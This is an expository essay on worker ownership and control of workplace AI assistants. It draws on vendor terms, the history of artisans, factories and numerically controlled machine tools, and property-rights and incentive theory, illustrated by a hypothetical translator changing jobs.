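# Worker control over AI tools and the ownership of AI-assisted production

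## What it means to own or control an AI tool at work

When part of a job runs through an AI system, either the worker or the employer who pays for the system may decide which one to use, how closely to follow it and what happens to the record it leaves. Who gets to decide is part of an older argument about the means of production, which are the tools, machines and materials that work requires besides labour, and now also AI systems and the data they run on. An artisan who owned his chisels could use them as he liked, keep other people from using them and take them to the next workshop. Someone who works with a chatbot or a coding assistant usually has only some of those powers.

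Owning an AI tool means holding legal rights in it, while controlling it means deciding in practice how it is used. An employer almost never owns the AI model its staff use, but can still dictate a great deal about how they use it. People who argue about AI at work often make mistakes because they treat ownership and control as the same thing.

### The layers of an AI tool

A chat assistant of the kind that OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude) sell to companies is built on a model, the trained network that turns a request into a reply. The model runs on computing hardware, normally in a data centre far from the office. The user reaches it through an account, which determines who can log in and which features work. The account holds configuration: saved instructions, memories the assistant has stored from earlier sessions, and connections to company systems such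 as email or a document store. Using the tool leaves logs of conversations, uploaded files and times. It also produces output, such as a translated page or working code.

Some of these layers are much easier to divide between two parties than others. *Expertise capture in workplace AI* (Ekelhart, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) separates a "context layer", the material that a system feeds to the model as it runs, from a "parameter layer", the model's learned weights. A glossary in the context layer is a file that someone can find, copy or delete. If a company trains a model on that glossary, its effect is spread across the weights, so nobody can hand it back.

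To describe split ownership, many lawyers and philosophers follow Honoré, who in 1961 analysed ownership as a bundle of rights that can vary from case to case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Property and Ownership* (2004) lists four parts of an ordinary title: the liberty to use a thing, the right to possess it exclusively, and the powers to license its use to others and to transfer it. For software, it is more practical to ask who may use a layer, change it, exclude others from it, take it away and earn from it. The table gives the usual answers for a vendor-hosted assistant on an employer's account.

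| Layer | Use | Change | Exclude others | Take away | Earn from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Employer and staff, by permission | Vendor | Vendor | Vendor | Vendor, through fees |
| Hardware | Vendor, on customers' behalf | Vendor or cloud company | Vendor or cloud company | Vendor or cloud company | Vendor or cloud company |
| Account | Worker, while employed | Employer's administrator | Administrator, and vendor | Employer, while it pays | Vendor, through fees |
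| Configuration | Worker, and colleagues if shared | Worker, within the administrator's limits | Employer | Employer; worker can sometimes copy the text | Employer |
| Logs | Employer; vendor for limited purposes | Employer | Employer | Employer | Employer |
| Output | Employer | Employer | Employer, as far as copyright reaches | Employer | Employer |

In the first two rows, the employer rents the AI tool and does not own it. Even where OpenAI lets a business install some of its software on the business's own machines, its *Service terms* grant only a limited licence and require the customer to delete every copy when the contract ends. The vendor can also keep access to the logs. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* allow the company to retain and review what customers type into certain designated models, even if a customer had an agreement that Anthropic would store nothing.

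Ownership of output is more complicated than the table suggests. OpenAI's services agreement with businesses assigns output to the customer, which here means the company, not the employee. Under the work-for-hire doctrine in US copyright law, which O'Reilly's *Who owns the code Claude wrote* applies to programmers, the employer also owns what employees create within the scope of their job. But the law firm Venable warns in *Caution* (2026) that businesses may not fully own AI-generated material, however much they spent on making it. An employer in that position can still use the text but may lack the right to stop a competitor from copying it.

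### Three kinds of control

Control over the product covers what gets made, to what standard and by when. Employers and customers had this control long before AI. Control over the method covers which tool the worker uses, the order of the steps, and whether she may overrule the tool when she thinks it is wrong. Control over the record covers who can see, keep, delete and reuse the traces the work leaves. An artisan's chisels left no such traces, so this third kind of control has no good parallel in the old workshop.

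A manager's instructions can determine who controls how work is done with an AI tool, even when ownership of the tool stays the same. Partnership on AI's *AI and Job Quality* draws on interviews with customer service agents in India whose employers supplied software that listens to calls and displays advice, such as a likely fix for the caller's problem or a warning to speak more slowly. At some companies, managers made clear that the prompts were optional. At others, agents had to follow them except perhaps in extreme circumstances. Agents in both groups could recall the software being wrong, but those who were free to ignore it felt more in control of the service they gave. The interviews cannot measure how large this difference was.

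Knowing who owns workplace chats is not enough to tell an employee who can read or export them. OpenAI sells employers both ChatGPT Business and ChatGPT Enterprise, and the two plans give different access. On the Business plan, administrators do not automatically see members' chats, and members cannot export their own data, as OpenAI explains in *Managing data, sharing, and privacy in ChatGPT Business*. On the Enterprise plan, a workspace owner can pull a time-stamped record of conversations, files and stored memories through an interface that OpenAI described in *New tools for ChatGPT Enterprise*.

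Adams-Prassl, Ferreras and colleagues, in *Current AI Challenges to the Future(s) of Work*, trace an employer's authority over the people who use its tools to the structure of the corporation, in which those who supply the capital govern and those who supply the labour have no matching say. They also point out that most firms buy their software from a small number of suppliers and then adjust it. For example, a supplier builds a face-recognition system, and the employer chooses how sure the system must be of a match before the door opens. The employer therefore governs staff through settings and workplace rules, even though it rents the underlying software. It could equally order staff to use a tool that they pay for themselves, since its authority comes from the employment relationship and not from the software licence.

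Property theorists disagree about what is central to ownership. The traditional view is that it is the right to exclude others. Katz and Dagan, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, put more weight on the owner's power to set the agenda for how a thing is used. With a chisel the two go together, because only one person can hold it at a time. But a hosted model serves millions of customers at once, so excluding others matters much less to a worker than who sets the agenda for the model's use. This is a reason to favour Katz and Dagan's view.

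The right to earn from an AI tool can also be separate from the right to decide how it is used. *Beyond Provenance* (Chen, Qin and Lin, 2026) models the memory that an assistant builds up about a person, which the person and the platform produce together. In the model, a share of the income and a say over the memory's use affect different decisions, and neither can replace the other. The model doesn't include an employer, but the distinction also applies at work. A bonus for a worker whose prompts prove useful would give her no say over who runs them.

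### Four arrangements

A self-owned tool is one the worker owns outright and can take to another job. The nearest AI equivalent is an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download) that runs on the worker's own computer, with her instructions stored in her own files. With a private account, the worker rents the tool from the vendor through a subscription in her own name, though it feels like ownership.

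The other two are employer-provided tools, which the employer pays for and administers. With an optional employer account, staff can choose whether to use the assistant. A compulsory account comes with a usage mandate, a rule that staff must use AI, sometimes with a numerical target and a penalty for missing it. The vendor's contract can be identical in both cases. The property rights are then the same, and only control over the method of work differs.

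### A translator changes employer

A hypothetical technical translator employed by an industrial pump manufacturer uses an AI assistant to translate German manuals into English. Over two years, she has built a glossary of about two thousand terms, a page of standing instructions (never shorten a safety warning, address the reader in the imperative) and a set of corrected sample translations. The assistant has also stored memories of her preferences. She then takes a job with a different manufacturer.

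Some things are the same under any arrangement. When she leaves, she takes her know-how, the practical skill she has never fully written down, and the finished manuals stay behind. The glossary probably belongs to the pump company too, whichever machine it is stored on. In *Who owns AI skill files*, the attorney Aaron Hall says that the employer owns reusable AI instruction files an employee writes as part of the job, but that contractors' work is treated differently. For freelance translators in the United States, according to Smith (2012), a contract can make the client the legal author of commissioned work, while in Europe the two sides have to settle the matter in their agreement. Translators argued about ownership well before chatbots. Smith (2009) describes a trade in translation memories, files that pair past sentences with their translations, and asks whether clients who demanded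 the file along with the translation had any right to it.

If she owns the tool, everything still works when she leaves, because the model, instructions, memories and logs are on her computer and no administrator can switch them off. *Memory as Asset* (2026), a paper on who should hold an assistant's memory, also says local storage gives individuals strong control over their data. However, she may have no legal right to use her copy of the pump company's terminology for a competitor. Owning the tool also does not oblige her new employer to let her use it.

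With a private account, she keeps her login and what the assistant has stored about her habits when she starts the new job. How secure that is depends on the vendor. Under OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), she, rather than OpenAI, owns her output, but she cannot transfer the account to anyone. OpenAI can suspend the account if it decides that she has broken the rules, and can raise the price on 30 days' notice. It caps its liability at a year's fees or $100, whichever is greater. If she signed up with her work email address, the pump company may be able to absorb the account and read what is in it. According to OpenAI's *What is a ChatGPT Enterprise workspace?*, some employers also require new joiners to merge their personal workspace into the company's, and this merge cannot be undone. She could therefore lose two years of work to her new employer even if she kept it when she left the old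 one.

She may also find that the new employer allows only a competing assistant. She can then carry some of her set-up across as text. Anthropic explains how in *Import and export your memory from Claude*, though it calls imports experimental and says they do not always work. Instructions tuned to one assistant may also work less well in another. *Memory as Middleware for Self-Improving AI Agents* (2026) describes programmers whose preferences and learned fixes are scattered across the separate memory files of several coding assistants, and who have to translate or rewrite them to move them from one assistant to another.

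If her employer provides an account but doesn't require her to use it, she loses access as soon as an administrator removes her. What happens to her work then depends on the vendor. On ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Data retention when a member is removed from a workspace*, her projects and any custom version of ChatGPT she built pass to a workspace owner, so a colleague could be using her translation assistant the next day. On Claude, according to Anthropic's *What happens to a user's data when they are removed*, colleagues cannot open her private projects, and instruction files she never shared stay on an account she can no longer enter. The employer's top administrator can still export her chats and project data, but she can lose a working tool without anyone else gaining one. Because using the assistant was optional, she could have worked without it or kept the glossary in a notebook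 if she had expected to lose access.

If her employer requires her to use a company account, she loses the same files on the same day. But for the two years before that, she could not keep her method out of the company's system, so the company likely has a fuller record of her corrections, and she has had less practice working any other way. If the company trained a model on those corrections, no exit procedure can extract her contribution from the model's weights.

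Crimmins, in *The enterprise agent portability problem is coming*, proposes dividing the configuration so that the organisation keeps its data and the professional keeps her structured way of thinking. The principle is sensible but hard to apply to a glossary. Suppose an entry reads, "Use 'isolation valve' here, because this customer's engineers once closed the wrong one." The entry reflects her craft of choosing terms by what a tired engineer might misread, but it also contains confidential information about the customer's accident. Ekelhart and colleagues raise this problem of rules and client details sharing a sentence, and regard it as an open question whether software can reliably separate them.

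What the pump company keeps will also go out of date. In Chen and colleagues' model, a memory stays accurate only while the person it describes keeps correcting it. A list of valve names should stay accurate longer than a profile of someone's preferences, but new products will need new terms, and she will not be there to choose them.

We need evidence to know how much the arrangement matters in practice. A translator may work differently on a company account than on her own, or she may write the same instructions either way. If her glossary makes her successor faster, the gain could go to the successor, the employer, the vendor or the customer, and some of it might even reach her. If workers have lost their say over the method or the record, it is far from obvious that owning the tool would restore it better than a legal right or a union contract would.

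## What history shows about artisans, factories and programmed machines

A translator who owned her AI tool outright would be in roughly the position of an artisan who owned his chisels. That position was often weaker than it sounds, since many weavers and metalworkers in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries owned their tools but still worked on a merchant's terms. Some factory workers in the 1970s, by contrast, had a good deal of say over machines their employer owned.

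### Artisans and outworkers

In the guild towns of early modern Europe, a master artisan typically owned his hand tools and workshop, chose his own methods and taught the trade to apprentices who worked beside him. His guild, the association that regulated the local trade, limited his control. It might set the length of an apprenticeship, cap the number of apprentices and fine him for poor work. The same rules kept newcomers out, which gave him reason to accept them.

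Far more people controlled their own pace than owned a workshop. According to Clark's *Factory Discipline* (2003), most European industrial workers before the Industrial Revolution decided when and how fast they worked, and many drank beer on the job. The first capitalist workshops changed little about how people worked. Their owners hired spinners, potters and locksmiths who already knew their trades. Harry Braverman points out in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* that these workers kept immediate control of production because they were the ones who knew how to do the work.

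Under the putting-out system, a merchant delivered raw materials to people's homes and paid them for what they made. A weaver might own the loom, but the merchant owned the yarn and the cloth. Merchants often lent workers money too. *Will the Real Bosses Please Stand Up* (Maxine Berg, 1988) reports that outworkers who were nominally free to deal with other merchants frequently owed so much to one master that they could not leave him. Nailmakers in the West Midlands complained in 1655 that the ironmongers they worked for were "Egyptian Taskmasters".

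Workers fared much better under the system in some places than in others. In mid-eighteenth-century Lancashire, small cotton middlemen, whom Berg likens to village milkmen, competed for the work of cottage households. Journeymen in the Sheffield metal trades had their own tools and forges and moved in and out of independence. But in the East Midlands, where too many people were looking for work, merchants drove framework knitters very hard. Knitters there commonly rented the knitting frame, the main tool of their trade.

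Berg attributes these differences mainly to the supply of labour. Where farming arrangements or town rules limited the number of workers, no small group of merchants could dominate them. If she is right, owning the loom mattered less to a weaver than having more than one merchant to work for.

Working at home did not keep a method secret, either. James Hargreaves was an outworker for the manufacturer Robert Peel in 1764, when he built his first spinning jenny, a hand-powered machine that spun several threads at once. Peel had no record of how the Hargreaves household worked, but he noticed that it was delivering more and better yarn. He got Hargreaves to explain why, and then insisted on making the invention public. The Peels grew rich, while Hargreaves never prospered.

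### From commanding the work to redesigning it

In manuscripts of 1861–63, Karl Marx distinguished two ways in which an employer can take over production. Under formal subsumption, the employer commands work that people keep doing in the old way. Under real subsumption, the employer redesigns the work itself, so the method no longer comes from the worker. If a merchant brings twelve handloom weavers into a shed and sets their hours, this is only formal subsumption. If he then installs power looms and hires people to mind them, it becomes real subsumption. A rough test is whether the workers could carry on if the owner disappeared and left the equipment behind. The handloom weavers could, much as before, but the loom minders might not know how to set up or repair the power looms.

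Satomi Mikamoto's *Real Subsumption and AI* (2026) argues that formal subsumption is never complete without real subsumption, because workers who keep their knowledge also keep some autonomy. Braverman's 1974 book is largely about how employers try to acquire that knowledge. He starts from the fact that an employer who hires someone for a day buys a capacity to work and cannot know in advance how much work will get done. The American engineer Frederick Taylor, who promoted "scientific management" at the start of the twentieth century, set out to remove this uncertainty. Taylor reckoned that managers had less than a tenth of their workers' practical knowledge.

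In Braverman's reading, Taylor's remedy had three parts. Managers first made production independent of the workers' skill. They then took planning away from the people who did the work. Finally, they used their monopoly of knowledge to dictate every step. They prepared written instructions at least a day ahead that gave the task, the method and the exact time allowed. Braverman thought the separation of planning from doing was far more important than the stopwatch for which Taylor is famous.

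Paul Thompson objected that Braverman had deliberately left class struggle out of his account, and so missed how resistance changes both technology and jobs. Mikamoto replies that Braverman did list workers' attitudes and history among the limits on what an employer can get from them. The reply is fair but limited, because mentioning resistance is much easier than tracing its effect on a particular machine or pay scale. Andrew Friedman argued that Braverman had mistaken one management strategy for management in general. Employers can also give skilled staff discretion and rely on their goodwill, which Friedman called "responsible autonomy".

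Skill can also move rather than disappear. *Social choice in machine design* (Noble, 1979) describes how managers in late nineteenth-century metalworking tried to shift skill away from machine operators, and how toolmaking became a specialised trade. John Bellamy Foster, who wrote the introduction to a later edition of Braverman's book, answers that its argument was about polarisation, in which a few people get the planning and the rest get what is left over. On that reading, the average level of skill in a firm could stay the same while most of its workers lost skill, and a study that reported only the average would miss the loss.

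### Why factories replaced cottages

In his 1974 article *What Do Bosses Do?*, the economist Stephen Marglin argued that capitalists divided up work, and later gathered it in the first factories, because this made them indispensable to production and gave them a larger share of the proceeds. He held that factories could succeed without better machines, since "discipline and supervision could and did reduce costs without being technologically superior".

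This claim relies on a strict meaning of efficiency. A method is technically superior if it gets more output from the same inputs, including the worker's effort. Suppose a weaver makes forty yards of cloth in a forty-hour week at home, and sixty yards in a sixty-hour week at the factory for only slightly more pay. The employer pays less per yard because the weaver gives up free time for little extra pay, but an hour of weaving still produces one yard.

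The historian David Landes replied in 1986 with *What Do Bosses Really Do?* He thought the division of labour cut costs because employers could give simple tasks to cheaper workers and because repetitive tasks gave people ideas for machines. He accepted that employers wanted more control over the work. But cottage production was so cheap that factories beat it only when they had powered machinery, so what mattered, he wrote, was "not the wish, but the muscle". Oliver Williamson offered a third explanation, that factories saved on transport, stocks and quality checks regardless of who ran them.

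Some years before Marglin, Paul Samuelson had asked why workers don't hire the machines and keep the profit if bosses contribute nothing, which is a difficult question for views like Marglin's. Berg's evidence on credit suggests one reason is that people already in debt to a merchant could not finance a mill. Economists' formal models of ownership suggest other reasons.

The cleanest way to decide between Marglin and Landes would be to compare the output of the same machine at home and in a workshop. Landes would have the better case if spinners with identical jennies produced more per hour in the workshop, and Marglin would if they produced more per week but the same per hour. This comparison requires records of hours worked at home, which cottage families had little reason to keep. Marglin showed that spinners, handloom weavers and filemakers used similar techniques in cottages and in factories.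 That proves that unpowered factories were possible, but not that they could have driven the cottages out of business.

The water frame, a spinning machine that Richard Arkwright patented in 1769, is a better test. The patented version was small and had a handle, and a replica in London's Science Museum spins very well, though Landes says the machine ran on power and belonged in factories from the start. A historian whom Berg quotes thinks Arkwright's partnership feared that people who could use the machine at home would also copy it there. The partners therefore licensed it only in units of a thousand spindles, which made economic sense only in a water-powered mill. By the time Arkwright lost the patent in 1785, nobody thought of using the technique on a smaller scale.

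So this machine went into the factory because of a licence, not because of its engineering. That is a problem for Landes's argument but helps Marglin's, because Marglin counted patent protection among the factory's advantages to capitalists, although the licence had little to do with supervising spinners.

People at the time cared a great deal about who owned which machine. The early jennies had twelve to sixteen spindles and fitted in a cottage, and a petition of the period described them as "in the Hands of the Poor", in contrast to Arkwright's machines. Berg lists attacks on machinery in 1767 and 1769 and major riots in 1779, when crowds attacked Arkwright's machines and the larger jennies, contrary to Landes's view that there had been virtually no resistance to the early textile inventions. The defenders of Arkwright's Cromford mill collected fifteen hundred small arms and a battery of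 cannon. The small jenny also did a lot of harm, even though workers owned it, because families in farming districts lost the hand spinning that had helped them get by to other workers who had the machine.

Landes also needs to explain why such superior machines spread so slowly abroad. On the eve of the French Revolution, England had 20,000 jennies and about 200 Arkwright-type mills, while France had fewer than 900 jennies and eight mills. Cheaper French labour may account for some of the gap. On balance, Landes seems right that factories without power could not have displaced cottage production. But the technology did not determine who would own the machines or how large they would be, and on that point Marglin has the stronger argument.

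### Two ways to automate a lathe

Noble's history of machine tools provides the closest precedent for this argument about AI, because engineers in the 1940s found two ways to automate the same job and only one depended on a machinist to write the program. A machine tool, such as a lathe or a milling machine, cuts metal to a precise shape. The machinist guided it with cranks and levers, judging by eye, ear and touch how the cut was going. To automate the machine, someone had to put that guidance on a tape.

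General Electric (GE) and a few smaller firms developed record-playback in 1946 and 1947. A machinist made the first part by hand while a recorder stored the machine's movements on magnetic tape, and playing back the tape produced identical parts. The tape captured things the machinist could not have written down, including small adjustments he made without thinking.

In numerical control, a programmer in an office turned the blueprint into a mathematical description of the part, then into a path for the cutting tool, and finally into hundreds or thousands of coded instructions. The programmer did not need to touch the machine but had to anticipate everything it would do, which made programming slow and expensive.

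Record-playback also offered employers a way to rely on fewer skilled machinists. In *Forces of Production*, Noble's fuller 1984 account, one of its promoters at GE calls it a "multiplier for the few outstanding machinists", which would let a firm hire cheaper operators for everything else. Even so, someone on the shop floor had to make the first part. Erik Christenson's 1968 survey of automatic machinery in British factories found that machinists had kept their old pay scale and control of the process only where they used record-playback or another manual way of programming. The survey found just six record-playback machines, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

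Numerical control won mainly because the US Air Force paid for it. John Parsons, who made helicopter rotor blades, persuaded the Air Force to back the idea in 1949, and engineers at MIT did most of the research. The military spent at least $62 million on it over the next ten years. Private firms showed little interest until 1955, when the Air Force committed to buying, installing and maintaining more than a hundred of the machines in its contractors' factories. The Air Force also wanted aircraft parts that had to be cut along four or five axes at once, which record-playback could not do. With the government paying, manufacturers had no particular reason to make the equipment cheap enough for a small workshop.

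Noble argues that managers also wanted control. In 1946 GE lost a bitter strike in which machinists played a leading part, and it kept its automation project secret from the union. A visitor to a record-playback demonstration asked for "something that will do what we say, not what we do". A GE engineer who worked on both systems told Noble that record-playback left control of speeds, cuts and output with the machinist, while numerical control gave it to management, "and why shouldn't we have it?"

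These quotations don't settle the matter. The project that GE launched after the strike produced record-playback, so a wish to discipline machinists did not lead straight to numerical control. *Forces of Production* also gives many technical and commercial reasons for record-playback's failure. A tape made by tracing a template reproduced every error in the template. The control motors added small errors during recording and again during playback, at a time when aircraft firms were obsessed with accuracy. Visitors saw an unfinished system with about two hundred electronic tubes. GE then offered it only to machine-tool builders, who did not want to make their own designs obsolete, so small workshops that might have liked it never heard of it. Noble says he stresses control partly because other writers leave it out. An EBSCO encyclopedia entry suggests only that the reliance on machinists may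 have contributed to managers' dissatisfaction.

Stronger evidence of the control motive comes from what managers did after they bought the machines. Noble asked two managers in Connecticut why operators couldn't write the simpler programs themselves. They said that operators couldn't set cutting speeds or understand the programming, but conceded that operators had always set the speeds and often read the tapes to see what was coming. One of them finally admitted that management did not want operators to write the programs.

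### What happened on the shop floor

Numerically controlled machines still needed skilled operators in the late 1970s. Tools wore down, castings varied and programs contained mistakes, so someone at the machine had to make corrections. Firms that put unskilled people on the new equipment soon reversed the decision, because a crash was very expensive. Operators also continued to limit their output. In some workshops, Noble found all the speed dials set to 70 or 80 percent of the programmed rate. Some managers responded by programming the machines at 130 percent. Others locked the dials, and then had trouble producing usable parts.

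Noble also compared two factories with similar products and numbers of employees. Both used the same newer type of machine, which had a small computer that let people edit programs on the spot. At GE's plant in Lynn, Massachusetts, management forbade operators to edit programs and often locked the controls. If a program failed on the night shift, when no programmers were in the building, the machine was likely to stand idle until morning. At a state-owned weapons factory in Kongsberg, Norway, operators routinely edited programs and sent the corrected versions to a programmer for approval. One programmer there said he didn't mind because "the operator knows best".

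Neither group of operators owned anything. The Norwegians had a powerful union, helpful laws and several years of preparation. In 1971 their national union had hired the Norwegian Computing Center to study the new technology for it, without management's involvement. At Kongsberg, the union then appointed a "data shop steward", a former assembly worker who examined each new system before management introduced it. A second person had the job of making sure the steward did not become a technician out of touch with the shop floor. The steward found that new systems always came with features for monitoring workers. Noble admits that Kongsberg was unusual even for Norway, so it shows what was possible with these machines, not what was likely.

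In December 1984, B. Kuttner, who ran a tool-and-die systems company in Michigan, wrote to The New York Review of Books that Noble had looked at the wrong factories. Aerospace companies separated programming from cutting, but Kuttner believed that about 90 percent of the machines were in small workshops, where the same experienced machinist did both and gained skill in the process. James Fallows, who had reviewed the book, replied that in a 1983 survey, plants with more than a hundred employees had 60 percent of numerically controlled equipment.

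Kuttner's figure therefore looks badly wrong, but Fallows's figure gives Noble little support, because the same large plants had 60 percent of all machine tools. By 1983 numerical control was no more concentrated in large plants than metalworking in general, and Fallows agreed that small workshops were increasing their share. Noble's argument fits the subsidised early decades much better than the later period, when the machines got cheaper.

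### How far the comparison with AI holds

New Labor Forum's *Contesting the Idea of Progress* treats AI as the latest round of the process Braverman described. It notes that clerical work survived the office computers of the 1950s, but that employers replaced skilled secretaries and clerks with larger numbers of poorly paid women who punched cards all day. Something similar could happen with AI, though the comparison with older machinery works better on some points than on others.

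The comparison with record-playback works well for the capture of skill. Mikamoto describes how Kirin, the Japanese brewer, built an AI system to plan production. Training a professional brewer takes a decade or more, so Kirin interviewed skilled staff at each factory and combined their know-how with past production records. This is very close to record-playback, except that managers now use the system to draw up the plans that skilled workers used to make. Mikamoto concludes that AI lets employers take workers' knowledge without meeting resistance. Kirin is a poor example of that, since a brewer can always be unhelpful in an interview. The claim is more convincing for systems that learn from records people produce as they do their jobs. A tape reproduced one part, but a model trained on work data may also be able to handle a job that the original worker never did.

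The split between planning and doing carries over to AI much less reliably. Numerical control needed mathematics and, for difficult parts, a large computer, so employers had at least a practical excuse for putting the programmers in an office. An AI assistant takes instructions in ordinary language, which the person doing the job can usually write. That makes it more like the machines at Kongsberg and Lynn, whose programs operators could edit if management let them. An employer that locks the instructions, or orders staff to follow whatever the assistant recommends, is making the same choice GE made at Lynn.

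Machinists kept much of their bargaining power because programmed machines went wrong. People who check an AI system's work have some of the same protection, as long as their corrections are worth paying for. That protection is not very secure, because a supplier can improve a model for every customer at once, whereas each workshop had to deal with its own worn tools and rough castings.

The artisan comparison is weakest on ownership, because employers do not own the AI tool either. GE could keep running a lathe if its maker went bankrupt. An employer with an AI subscription can't do that, and is in some ways more like the framework knitter paying rent. Employers have depended on tools they did not control before. Aircraft companies that adopted numerical control had to use APT, a programming language that a consortium controlled and that most metalworking firms could not afford to help shape.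 Arkwright licensed his machine only by the thousand spindles, but AI companies sell single subscriptions, so a worker can rent much the same tool as a large firm. Building one is far more expensive. New Labor Forum puts the cost of training GPT-4 at $78 million and Google's Gemini Ultra at $191 million.

The low cost of copying also changes the old argument about why factories arose. Landes thought employers gathered workers together because powered machines were large and expensive, while Marglin thought they did it to supervise them. With AI, neither reason requires a shared building, because people can use the same model at home and the employer can read the logs from anywhere. A remote worker on a company account is in something like the putting-out system, except that the employer can now monitor work done at home.

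None of these cases has a good equivalent to updates by a third party. A lathe worked much the same from day to day, and a machinist could spend years learning its quirks. An AI vendor can change a model while both worker and employer are relying on it, unless the contract lets them keep an older version for a while. The worker's feel for the tool and the employer's tested instructions then go out of date. The data steward at Kongsberg could examine a new system once, before management installed it. With a hosted AI model, a steward would have to repeat the examination after every update, and managers might not know what had changed either.

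## Economic models of who should own a tool

Economists have had a formal answer since the 1980s to Samuelson's question of why workers don't hire the machines themselves. A tool becomes more valuable when people put effort into it, but they put in less if someone else can shut them out of it afterwards. The tool should therefore belong to the side whose effort matters most and most needs protection from being shut out. This is often the employer, but it doesn't have to be. Schmitz describes the property-rights theory behind this answer as the leading explanation of why some transactions happen inside firms and others in markets.

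### Why gaps in contracts make ownership matter

A contract might require a translator to use the company's assistant without specifying which department's glossary applies when two disagree. Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, distinguish specific rights, which a contract lists, from residual rights, which cover everything else. Listing every right would cost too much, so someone has to hold the residual rights. They define ownership as the purchase of these residual rights, which transfers control from one side to the other.

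In *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (1990), Hart and Moore defined ownership of an asset solely as the right to exclude other people from it. The owner of a machine decides who works on it, and the owner of an insurance company's client list decides who sees it. They treated the right to an asset's profits as separate. By their definition, an employer that rents an AI model but administers the accounts owns those accounts, because it can lock people out of them.

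The right to exclude affects each side's outside option, which is what it would get if the two failed to agree. In the theory, each side first decides whether to invest in learning or adapting the tool. This investment is too complicated to write into a contract, since a court could hardly judge whether a translator had "mastered" an AI assistant. Once both sides can see what the investment achieved, they bargain over the gain. By then the investor has spent the money or effort, and a non-owner whom the owner could lock out has to share the gain. A non-owner who expects this may not invest, which economists call the hold-up problem.

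Hart and Moore use the example of a chef on a luxury yacht to show how ownership affects a worker's decision to invest in a skill. Learning a new cuisine would cost the chef 100 and be worth 240 to a tycoon, the only possible customer. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef needs an agreement with both the skipper and the tycoon. An equal three-way split would give him 80, so he doesn't learn the cuisine. If the tycoon owns the yacht, the skipper is easy to replace, so the chef splits the 240 with the tycoon alone. He gets 120, so he learns the cuisine.

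An AI vendor can be in either skipper's position. A worker whose instructions run on only one vendor's assistant depends on that vendor as well as on her employer. If they also work on a rival's assistant, the vendor is replaceable and she has one fewer party to satisfy.

### An example with numbers

Suppose a worker can spend 20 on mastering an AI tool, which adds 30 to the value of the work. Her employer can spend 40 on connecting the tool to company systems, which adds 60. These numbers are invented, but the bargaining rule comes from a variant of the yacht example. The owner keeps the whole gain from its own investment because it could get that gain without the other party. The non-owner splits the gain from its investment equally with the owner.

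If the employer owns the tool, it spends 40 to get 60. The worker would have to spend 20 to get only 15, so she doesn't invest, and the total gain after costs is 20. If the worker owns the tool, she spends 20 to get 30. The employer would have to spend 40 to get only 30, so it doesn't connect the tool, and the total gain is 10. Employer ownership yields 10 more, but still less than the 30 the two could have gained if both had invested.

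Small changes to the numbers can reverse the result:

| Case | Worker spends / adds | Employer spends / adds | Total if employer owns | Total if worker owns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 20 / 30 | 40 / 60 | 20 | 10 |
| Tool takes longer to master but rewards it more | 40 / 70 | 40 / 60 | 20 | 30 |
| Ready-made connections to company systems | 20 / 30 | 25 / 60 | 35 | 45 |
| Tool is easier to learn | 14 / 30 | 40 / 60 | 36 | 16 |

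In the second case, the worker should own the tool because her skill has become the more valuable investment. In the third, connections are cheaper, so the employer is willing to invest even if it owns nothing, since half of 60 is more than 25. The employer no longer needs ownership as an incentive but the worker still does, so she should have it. In the fourth, anyone can learn the tool quickly, so the worker no longer needs ownership as an incentive but the employer still does, and the employer should own it. AI assistants could plausibly fit either of the last two cases, because they take instructions in ordinary language and vendors supply ready-made connections.

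The totals don't show how the money is divided. In the starting case, the worker gains 10 if she owns the tool and nothing if her employer does. The theory assumes that the two sides settle ownership in advance and share the benefit, so the employer might pay her 15 to give up the tool and still be 5 better off. But a worker who never owned the tool can't be paid to give it up. Hart and Moore also show that it can be efficient for an indispensable person to own an asset even if that person invests little, though Marglin would have asked how the boss became indispensable.

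The theory also makes the strong assumption that the parties cannot use contracts that might protect the non-owner, such as an advance agreement to share costs or revenue. According to *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), a renegotiable option contract raised investment in an experiment with people but failed when two AI agents did the bargaining. If the human result carries over to workplaces, a well-designed promise of payment could give workers some of the protection that ownership gives.

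### Why pay, tools and freedom go together

In *The Firm As A Subeconomy* (1999), Holmström objected that Hart and Moore's model, taken literally, explains why individuals own assets but not why firms do. He argued that firms own assets because ownership lets them set the "rules of the game" for the people who work with those assets.

This builds on *The Firm as an Incentive System* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1994), which argued that strong pay for results, worker ownership of assets and freedom from direct controls are complements. Each works better alongside the other two, so they should tend to appear together. The paper's main evidence was about sales forces. *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (Holmström, 2016) describes research by Anderson and Schmittlein on the electronics industry, where some sales agents were independent and others were employees. The independent agents were paid entirely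 by commission and could sell other manufacturers' products, while the employees earned a fixed wage and could not. Employment was more common where performance was hard to evaluate, or where work other than selling mattered, such as cooperating with other agents.

The explanation is that pay affects how people divide their attention. Sales are easy to count but customers' goodwill is not, so a high commission on sales draws time away from goodwill. An independent agent keeps the long-term returns from her customers, so neglecting them would reduce her own income. An employee doesn't keep those returns, so the firm pays her a fixed wage, which leaves her willing to spend her time as it asks. Because she has no commission to keep her attention on the firm's work, the firm also has more reason to forbid sidelines.

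For a single task, Holmström gives the best commission rate as 1 / (1 + rσ²c″), where r is how much the worker dislikes risk, σ² is how noisy the measure of her performance is, and c″ is how steeply the cost of extra effort rises. If their product is 1, she should get half of each extra unit of value. If a better measure cuts the noise to a quarter of that level, the rate rises to 80 percent. Holmström adds that firms should also restrict workers less when performance is easier to measure.

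One of these packages fits a freelance translator who is paid by the page, uses her own AI tool and chooses her own method, and the other fits a salaried translator who uses a company account and follows detailed instructions. Changing only part of a package can cause problems. If the salaried translator got a large bonus per page and could work however she liked, she would have a reason to skip the checking, because mistakes would mostly hurt the company's reputation.

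Requiring workers to meet a numerical target for AI use has a similar weakness, since they can use more AI without doing better work. Holmström's example of this kind of failure is Wells Fargo, which measured its branch managers' sales performance daily. Some managers opened accounts without customers' knowledge. The bank earned about $2.6 million from these accounts and paid $185 million in penalties.

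This gives employers a reason, apart from any desire for power, to control how work is done. The reason holds only to the extent that results are hard to measure. An employer that can easily judge a finished translation has less need to dictate how the translator uses AI.

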